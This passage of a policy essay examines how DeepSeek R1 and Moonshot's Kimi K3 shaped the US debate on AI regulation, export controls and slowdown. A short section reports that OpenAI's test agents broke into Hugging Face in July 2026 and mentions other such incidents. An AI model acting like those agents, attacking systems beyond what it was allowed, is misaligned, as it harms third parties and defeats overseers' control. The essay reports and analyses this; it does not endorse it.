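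R1 did not reduce this spending, though the investors who sold Nvidia had expected it to. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a House committee. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

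Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. The closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 64 per cent of the traffic at the start of that year and 62 per cent at the end. Their share then fell to 23 per cent by July 2026, although their total use was still growing.

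These figures show that R1 did not stop the boom, but they do not show that R1 caused or enlarged it, because demand for AI was growing quickly anyway. R1 probably affected the spending debate mainly by adding another argument for spending. According to Liu and Widder, American officials treated an efficient Chinese model as a reason to produce more energy and build data centres faster, although they could have concluded from its efficiency that fewer data centres were necessary.

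R1 sped up some decisions inside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 January that he would bring forward some releases in response to DeepSeek's "impressive model", and Meta reportedly assembled four teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Later in 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a family of its models, which Taboga counts as part of the American answer to Chinese competition. Releasing a model earlier may leave less time to test it, but does not by itself make the next model more capable.

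Companies paid for most of the response to R1 out of their own revenue and investors' money, whereas Congress had paid for most of the response to Sputnik. A president who wanted to slow AI after such a shock would therefore have to restrain private spending that was already growing, not merely decline to ask Congress for more.

### R1 as an argument against regulation

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order was the closest thing the United States had to a restraint on frontier AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Three days later he signed a replacement meant to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". R1 did not cause either decision, and both came before the market fell.

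R1 then became a justification for them. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek's success made the repeal more important, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted this remark with approval. For someone who later wants to restore such a rule, the order of these events may matter less than the China argument they would now have to overcome.

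In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In that passage he cited the industry's growth, not DeepSeek. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records. At the same hearing Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

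In July, the administration published its main policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In it, officials declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and proposed to roll back regulatory barriers, according to a retrospective on R1 by the German broadcaster DW. DW presents the plan as a response to DeepSeek, but the order of 23 January had already instructed officials to write such a plan within 180 days. R1 may have sharpened the plan's wording, but it was not the reason officials began writing it.

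The belief in a race with China predated R1. In his farewell address on 15 January, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. That month Axios reported, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that his senior officials had privately said they calculated every move and risk to keep China from getting there first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this thinking to the period after ChatGPT's release, when some officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage.

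This suggests that R1 did more to confirm the belief that American leadership was under threat than to create it. Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told a hearing in April that Congress had already understood this and that the threat was now "plain as day".

The argument did not always succeed. Thierer wanted Congress to override or suspend the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals he counted, because "fear-based policies" would let China win. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Many senators had called R1 a wake-up call six months earlier, but fear of China was not enough to make senators give up their own states' powers.

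R1 had a more direct influence on the debate about open-weight models. Some people had wanted to restrict their publication, since a company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. After R1, Thierer argued that Chinese models would take the place of American ones if the United States restricted its own, and others at CSIS recommended that the government encourage open models. Limits on publishing weights might improve safety, but they are hard to defend when a foreign company gives away a comparable model.

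### Measures against China

The attention and users that R1 brought to DeepSeek made the company a target for American politicians. Texas and several other states banned its app from government devices. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to ban all trade in AI technology with China, with heavy fines and prison sentences for violations.

On 16 April the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China published a joint report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. In the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they accused the company of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and slanting its answers to suit the party. The committee also claimed that DeepSeek had trained on material obtained unlawfully from American companies. It called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national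 security and recommended restricting exports of AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

The Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips in the same month, as Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) describes. R1 probably added to the pressure for this, but the Biden administration had already restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, closed a gap in the rules a year later and announced two more sets of controls in its last weeks.

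R1 was also weaker evidence about whether the controls worked than either side claimed. The H800 chips were legal when Nvidia first sold them. The 2022 rules limited chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia adapted its existing chips for China by permanently slowing only the data exchange. Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that such chips were undermining the policy, but it did not ban them until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023.

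Allen saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the further conclusion that companies could do without large numbers of advanced chips. He also described networks that smuggled the banned H100 chip, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had used H100s to train R1. DeepSeek had good reason to hide this if it was true, but several of its technical methods make most sense on chips with slow connections, which supports its claim to have used H800s for V3.

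The government has since loosened the controls repeatedly, including by allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites these changes as evidence that the United States was not racing consistently. By February 2026 a trade détente was leading Washington to shelve important curbs on Chinese technology, according to a Reuters headline in a list compiled by the Hoover Institution (2026). This would be hard to explain if R1 had been the main influence on chip policy, and trade talks evidently mattered more within a year.

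### One chip, four readings

Officials drew one set of lessons from R1, and people who discussed it online drew others. Liu and Widder, in a study called *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (2026), compared what the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They used American government documents, articles on Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, and posts on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each group they identified the dominant way of describing the Nvidia chips behind R1:

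| | Officials and state media | Internet users |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Still dependent on CUDA |

Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noticed that it depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, while Xinhuanet celebrated a Chinese triumph over sanctions. On Reddit, mainly investors discussed the chips.

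Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that officials in each country gave the chips a national meaning many enthusiasts did not share. People can measure how capable a model is even if they disagree about what a chip means, and the measurements show a gap that Chinese companies were narrowing. Reddit and Zhihu users are also not representative of either country, and describing the dominant theme in each group does not show how many people held it.

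Even so, the American half of the comparison resembles October 1957, when the alarm was louder in Washington than in Gallup's polls.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Soon after R1's release, Yasir Atalan wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that it was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and because AI advances through many small steps rather than one demonstration. Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that held the April hearing, was also wary of the label. Fist called the label "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He said Sputnik was a dramatic leap that the Soviets had made with their own technology, while DeepSeek was months behind and had built on American chips and research.

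Fist is right about DeepSeek but overstates the Soviet lead that Sputnik showed, since American satellite work in 1957 was about level with the Soviet effort. A shock can also become a Sputnik moment even if the rival isn't ahead. Within two days, politicians of both parties were treating R1 as a reason for a national effort, though it is less certain whether the wider public agreed.

Thierer (2025), by contrast, testified that his "worst fears came true" in January and that China had caught up. As evidence, he said that Alibaba and Tencent had both released models that outperformed R1 within two months. Some of these performance claims came from the companies themselves, but strong Chinese models did follow R1 quickly, which weakens Atalan's and Fist's case for calm.

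Fist, Thierer and Atalan responded to R1 with different policy recommendations. Fist wanted to keep the export controls, which he called the main and perhaps the only obstacle to Chinese parity, and asked for more federal research, including a large programme to understand how AI models work internally. Thierer doubted that controls could contain China and wanted fewer rules at home. Atalan wanted controls with narrower targets and better enforcement. Experts seem to have used R1 mainly to argue for policies they already wanted. Thierer had been arguing for light regulation since well before R1, and Fist drew many of his recommendations from a submission his institute had already made to the government.

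Thierer also used it to argue against global treaties on AI safety, which did not yet exist. In an essay he attached to his testimony, he wrote that they "would only tie the hands of Western nations" while China raced ahead. He added that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale, so there was little reason to expect China to keep its word on AI.

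R1 strengthens the first half of that argument, because if the West had stopped alone in January 2025, DeepSeek was close enough to pass it. R1 doesn't support the second half, because no treaty limited the model and DeepSeek broke no international promise by training it. Whether China would cheat on an agreement depends on what it would gain and whether others could catch it. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, and Fist saw this dependence as a source of American leverage. That leverage could help enforce a joint limit as well as win a race, but the smuggling that Allen described shows how many chips would still get through.

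## Did Kimi K3 weaken the calls for a slowdown in 2026?

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Washington was already arguing about whether the government should check powerful models before release. Few people in power were asking for restraint when R1 came out, so K3 is a better test of whether a rival's advance weakens such demands. But the United States had still accepted no binding limit on training that it could abandon. In the same fortnight, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company, so the effect of K3 is hard to separate from the effect of that accident.

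### Checks on release, not limits on training

The debate grew out of Anthropic's decision in the spring to withhold its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a major shift in Washington, where the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only two months before. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* explains that officials began to consider requiring government tests before release, with a role for the National Security Agency, although no law allowed them to do so.

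The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It asked, but did not require, companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, replied that only a deadline had changed, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). David Sacks, who no longer held the title of White House AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)).

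The government pressed companies harder than the order suggests. In June the government used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's best models, which led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By July officials were asking companies to hold back their most powerful models for a month of security checks, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026).

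Companies disliked these improvised demands and proposed more predictable systems. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in early June, the same week that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic went further and proposed a law that would let the government block a release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body like the one that American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration.

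| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Who would check models | Could they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | 2 June | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | No |
| Anthropic's proposed law | Mid-June | Independent testers | Yes, the government could |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mid-July | Independent experts, with industry funding | Unclear |
| Bessent's regulator | Mid-July | An agency that reports to the SEC | Unclear |

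None of these would have limited what companies may train, so none was a halt or a form of pacing. The closest thing to a slowdown was a bill that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced in June to pause data centre construction until Congress had passed safeguards. It went to committee and has not become law, according to NDTV (2026). When K3 appeared, the debate in Washington was about whether the government should check finished models and how strictly.

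### How good was K3?

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model in the world. Within a day, it became the first Chinese model to lead the testing platform Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. It beat both Fable 5 and Sol in blind front-end coding tests and outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

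K3 did less well on broader measures of ability. Artificial Analysis placed it third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, and Moonshot said that K3 trailed those two overall (News Anyway (2026)). Dean Ball, a former government adviser now at OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the best closed models and probably six. He added that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

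K3 was also less of a bargain than it seemed. AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reports that Bank of America analysts calculated its price to be about half of Sol's. But K3 uses many tokens, so each task cost an average of $0.94, compared with $1.04 for Sol, according to Artificial Analysis figures in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. It was still much cheaper than Opus 4.8, which averaged $1.80 per task.

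K3 therefore narrowed the gap without closing it, but the belief that spread in the first days went further. Thezvi quotes an Axios headline that said China had "just erased" America's lead, and notes that Axios based this on the Arena ranking. Outsiders could not correct this by testing the weights until Moonshot published them, about ten days after it announced K3, and by then the accusations and policy arguments of the first week were over. Semafor adds that running the most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, so most people could use it only through a company that hosted it.

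### A fall in share prices with several causes

On 17 July, shares fell more than 6 per cent in Taiwan and 4 per cent in Japan, according to Towfighi and Isidore's *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The Nasdaq dropped 2 per cent soon after it opened. Nvidia was down by more than 3 per cent during the day, far less than the 17 per cent it lost in one day after R1. American chip shares as a group lost about 10 per cent that week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal article.

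K3 was only one cause of the slump in chip shares. The main index of chip shares had fallen 4.65 per cent on 7 July, nine days before K3's release, after Samsung's results disappointed investors (The Straits Times' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026)). The memory-chip maker Micron had fallen by more than 30 per cent from its peak in late June. American attacks in Iran were pushing up oil prices, and Google had reportedly delayed a major model. The slump was continuing on 28 July, when dpa-AFX's *Ausverkauf bei Nasdaq-Werten mit KI-Bezug geht weiter* attributed it to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off and to Chinese competition in chipmaking equipment.

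As after R1, investors and politicians worried about different things. A capable model that anyone can download threatens the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not China is ahead. Semafor argued that Nvidia's shareholders should have welcomed K3 because it needs so many of the company's chips. In *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, Liu (2026) likewise found analysts who expected demand for computing power to keep rising. The fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that Americans feared losing a race, although it helped get the attention of officials who watch the markets.

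### "How you lose the AI race"

Sacks responded to K3 within a day. He called its results "concerning" and wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres, state regulation, and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios read the post as a direct response to Anthropic's proposal. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, also thought that K3 might make the government question reviews that slow down American companies, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

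Sacks already held this opinion before K3. On 8 June he had told the television host Larry Kudlow that with "an FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, "we could lose this AI race to China" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Others also used K3 to support their own views. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for scaring away talent. The AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were investing and wanted Congress to investigate (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The experts who testified about R1 had used that model in much the same way.

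Sacks's argument is a weak explanation of K3. Federal checks on new models were only weeks old, too recent to have held American companies back while Moonshot built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. K3 also fit the existing trend among Chinese models.

His argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, so a one-month wait before each release would use up a ninth to a sixth of it. But delaying a release does not stop development within the company, and it may slow Chinese companies that rely on the outputs of American models. Semafor suggested, on similar grounds, that American companies might protect themselves by keeping their best models private.

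Sacks's objection applies more clearly to rules that restrict American products permanently. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, as Axios notes, so customers who find an American model too limited could switch to K3. R1 had raised the same difficulty for limits on open weights. Thezvi complained that some people recklessly concluded that American companies should drop their precautions.

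### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 with stolen American technology. He claimed that Moonshot had copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable through large-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and had kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. He also claimed that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)).

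Kratsios published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) points out. The distillation claim has some support from elsewhere, since Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. But *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two releases. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone could not explain the results. Thezvi's view that distillation contributed to K3 but accounts for only part of its abilities seems the most likely.

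Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against companies that steal American intellectual property, and people in Washington again talked about banning Chinese models. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended American companies' use of Chinese models on the day Kratsios made his accusation. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quoted its technology editor, who objected that "you can't stop software at the border".

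The accusation gave the government a way to respond to K3 without loosening any rule at home. If K3 was strong because of stolen outputs and banned chips, the obvious remedy was to protect American models better and tighten export controls, and checks on American releases were irrelevant. Kratsios and Sacks served the same president and did not contradict each other, but their explanations of K3 supported different policies.

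### What became of pre-approval?

K3 did not end officials' interest in government checks in July. According to Claims Journal, they accelerated their work on rules after the release to give the industry more clarity. Bessent's plan for a regulator was then with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. A White House official said the administration was considering several proposals to strengthen cybersecurity and secure the American lead.

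This suggests that officials did not think they simply had to choose between oversight and speed. Companies had complained mainly that the government's demands were unpredictable, and an agreed procedure could reduce delays while keeping some checks. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised Hassabis's version. The same report described the administration's plan as closer to the voluntary June order than to its forceful treatment of Anthropic that month. K3 may therefore have strengthened support for milder rather than harsher oversight, although companies were already pushing for that.

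It is unclear what happened to Bessent's regulator afterwards. In mid-September he told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework to speed up innovation while keeping safeguards. He warned against letting the large laboratories "have regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and supported open models (Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Two weeks later the White House announced a voluntary accord. Anthropic's stronger proposal, which would let the government block a release, had not become law by early December.

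Mandatory pre-approval had lost ground before K3's public release. Officials considered it in May, but by 2 June Trump had signed an order that chose a voluntary system instead. That was six weeks before the release, so it is hard to credit K3 with defeating mandatory pre-approval.

### An accident in the same fortnight

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot released K3. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

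The two shocks began almost on the same day, but news of the accident reached the public more slowly than news of K3. Sacks wrote his post on 17 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents, so the first reactions to K3 show how people responded to a rival's advance alone. The reports on the accident came out in late August, when the excitement over K3 had faded. Reports of other incidents, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, kept the subject in the news.

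### September: calls for pacing and a voluntary accord

Some chief executives argued in July that they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up, according to Axios. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves "across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

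The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) called this a proposed slowdown, but the companies had promised less than that. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find a reason to slow down, but their presence does not in itself slow development. The actual pacing was in the second step, which no company could take alone.

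That reluctance to move alone shows the fear of a rival most clearly. A company that slows down by itself loses ground to American and Chinese competitors, and American companies that slow down together still have to consider China. Amodei's third step, global cooperation, was meant to address that problem. Competition did not stop the leaders of the two companies from publicly asking for pacing, but it probably did much to make their request conditional on others.

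Bessent's remark about regulatory capture, made at about the same time, was a reason to distrust these leaders. Sacks had made the same charge in July. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that smaller ones cannot, so they may gain from strict rules. But Anthropic had proposed penalties tied to global revenue, which would cost the largest companies the most. The charge may still be partly true, but that would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

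Trump did not want to slow down and has often said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as NDTV reports. On 29 September he and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord on company controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The companies promised to "self-police" after news of what their models had been doing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The audits resemble Amodei's first step, but the accord includes nothing like his second, the coordinated pace.

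Three days earlier Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had ended a three-day summit in Washington by agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. Hamit had warned in July that the accusations against Moonshot might add to the tension before this meeting. The two governments still agreed on this small measure, which the summer's accidents had made easier to justify.

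### Which shock mattered more?

The calls for a slowdown were louder in September than in July, so K3 did not silence them. It could still have made them weaker than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe the summer of 2026 without K3 or without the Hugging Face attack, so the best available evidence is who changed position and when.

Very few people seem to have changed position because of K3. Sacks, Marcus and Khosla drew conclusions that fitted their earlier interests or arguments, and the administration had settled on voluntary checks before the release. K3 sped up work that was already under way and gave opponents of regulation a new example. More new commitments followed the accidents, namely the promises on outside evaluators and the accord. The link is uncertain, because Amodei's essay also rested on AI systems' progress in improving themselves, and his company had been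 asking for stronger oversight since June.

K3 was also a fairly weak shock. It led one prominent ranking but not the overall field, and many experts said so within days. A Chinese model that clearly led on most measures would have made restraint harder to defend. The accident was a weak shock too, because it hurt a company rather than the general public. A more serious one might have led to compulsory rules.

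The two shocks could have such different effects partly because the government could respond to both at once. It could accuse Moonshot, threaten sanctions and promise to win the race while also asking American companies to accept audits. These measures conflict very little as long as nobody limits training. Under a binding cap on frontier models, responding to one shock would have directly conflicted with responding to the other, and the government would have had to choose.

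### November: a new Congress, new chip rules and Shenzhen

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders, an independent, had already proposed a halt to data-centre construction, half public ownership of American AI companies, and 20-year prison sentences for anyone who develops superintelligence. Of his three proposals, only the last directly targets which AI systems companies may develop.

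The election does not clearly show that voters oppose racing China. Polls show wide support for stricter regulation of AI, but many Americans were voting mainly on other issues. Voters also faced ballot questions on data centres, and most of them voted against the centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Their objections were largely to electricity bills, noise and pollution. These local complaints may slow AI more reliably than arguments about superintelligence, because a foreign breakthrough does not resolve them.

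Investors took the prospect of restraint seriously. On the Thursday after the election the Nasdaq fell by 5.5 per cent and Nvidia by 9.3 per cent, more than either had lost in the first hours of trading after K3. NDTV linked the fall to fears that Democrats would restrict data centres. One day's prices cannot prove that this was the cause, but companies that supply data centres with chips and power were among the biggest losers.

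A Democratic Congress can hold hearings and withhold funding, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that sweeping new laws were unlikely before 2029. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, expected data centres already under construction to keep AI models improving through 2028, and saw more risk to projects planned for later years.

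The government meanwhile made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, except for companies with headquarters in the United States. The scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China prompted the rule. Kratsios had said in July that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick was too slow to restrict some Nvidia sales, and Trump had put off tougher limits because he did not want to "insult China" just before a visit.

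That visit was to Shenzhen, where Trump met Xi at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that began on 18 November. AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump rejected global regulation in his speech to the other leaders, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. He also suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

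Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the chip scandal, because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. She also thought that after the midterms Trump could deliver less of what he promised. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the new Congress convenes.

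## How does a rival's advance become a demand to speed up?

Sputnik and R1 led to demands for action because they contradicted expectations, left room for alarming conclusions about the rival, and gave politicians and advocates an occasion to propose a remedy. The advances themselves did not determine what governments should do. Social scientists have theories about each of these steps, but they developed most of them for other subjects, such as disasters and arms races, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on a halt to frontier AI.

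### Surprise and ambiguous evidence

Lehman, in *Sputnik Like Events*, writes that few technological surprises are totally unexpected, and Project Ploughshares' *The Sputnik moment re-examined* notes that even Sputnik did not surprise the American military. The size of a shock therefore depends on what the public has already heard as well as what the rival has done. The training cost that alarmed investors in January 2025, for example, had been published in a paper a month earlier.

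A halt could make people easier to surprise. If a government has told its citizens that frontier development has stopped, even a modest foreign advance contradicts what they believe. People who see new models every month may hardly notice the same advance.

People then have to infer the rival's position from the event, which is harder for AI than for weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge its abilities. People also disagree about what to measure. A Foreign Policy article, relayed in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that Washington watches models' technical scores while Beijing cares more about how widely its factories and other users adopt AI. If so, a strong Chinese model may reveal little about whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

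Under a halt, the rival could have built the same model by cheating or by finding a more efficient way to train permitted models. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that officials tend to interpret ambiguous evidence about another state to fit their existing beliefs. Officials who already expected the rival to cheat would probably see the model as proof.

### Cues, proposals and blame

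Most citizens cannot judge a rocket or a language model, so they rely on *elite cues*, the signals that politicians, experts and the press give about how to interpret an event. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that attentive citizens move together when party leaders agree and follow their own side when the leaders disagree. After Sputnik, Democrats raised the alarm while a Republican president played it down. After R1, leaders of both parties spoke of a wake-up call within a day or so. A halt endorsed by both parties should therefore be safer than one identified with a single president, because the opposition would have less reason to attack it.

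Some cues go further and turn an issue into a matter of survival. *Securitisation theory*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, describes how leaders do this and so justify measures they could not otherwise defend. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies the theory to AI and finds that the impulse to treat AI as a matter of survival is global, while the resulting measures depend on each country's institutions.

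Advocates then attach proposals to the event, often ones they wrote long before it. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and political moods as streams that usually flow separately. When an event brings them together, a *policy window* opens, and advocates with a proposal ready have a short time to promote it. In late 2024, about two months before R1 appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", had earlier written an essay against AI safety regulation. Transformer reports that the essay described Chinese global dominance as the single greatest risk of AI.

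Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines *focusing events* as sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. A rival's model does no direct harm at home, so it fits the definition only through the harm people expect from it. R1 came closest to fitting on 27 January, when share prices fell, rather than on the day of its release.

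*Threat inflation* means exaggerating a danger beyond what the evidence supports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist Jack Snyder on past threat inflation by groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies, and likens the technology industry's lobbying about China to these cases. Some lobbyists probably believe what they say, and a commercial interest does not make a claim false. But companies know more than legislators about how capable their own and rival models are, so legislators struggle to check the companies' claims.

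*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the policy that such claims support "Regulation Sacrifice." On this view, a country must reach the most advanced capabilities first and secure its lead before norms or treaties can erode it, so its government should regulate as little as possible. Anyone who accepts this already thinks a halt is a mistake, and a foreign breakthrough makes the case against one more urgent.

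Leaders also expect more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Few voters will miss the money a president wastes on a false alarm, but a president who ignores a real one may be remembered for losing the race. Eisenhower's spending to calm public fears, which Payne documented, fits this pattern. Kennedy also suffered no obvious political damage when the missile gap he had campaigned on turned out not to exist. However, two episodes from the same few years are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither involved a technology that voters themselves feared.

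### One model, two readings

In this example with invented numbers, two states have agreed not to train AI beyond a certain capability. One government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is within a year of the forbidden capability. The rival then releases a surprisingly strong model. Officials judge that such a release would be 60 per cent likely if the rival were that close and 20 per cent likely if it were not.

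Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability using new evidence, gives the new chance that the rival is close. Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 100 and release the model in 60 of those. It would not be close in the other 900 but would still release the model in 180. The model therefore appears 240 times, and the rival is close in 60 of those cases, or 25 per cent.

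Other officials think a rival that was not close would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing the model. On that estimate, false alarms fall from 180 to 45, and the rival is close in 60 of 105 cases, or 57 per cent.

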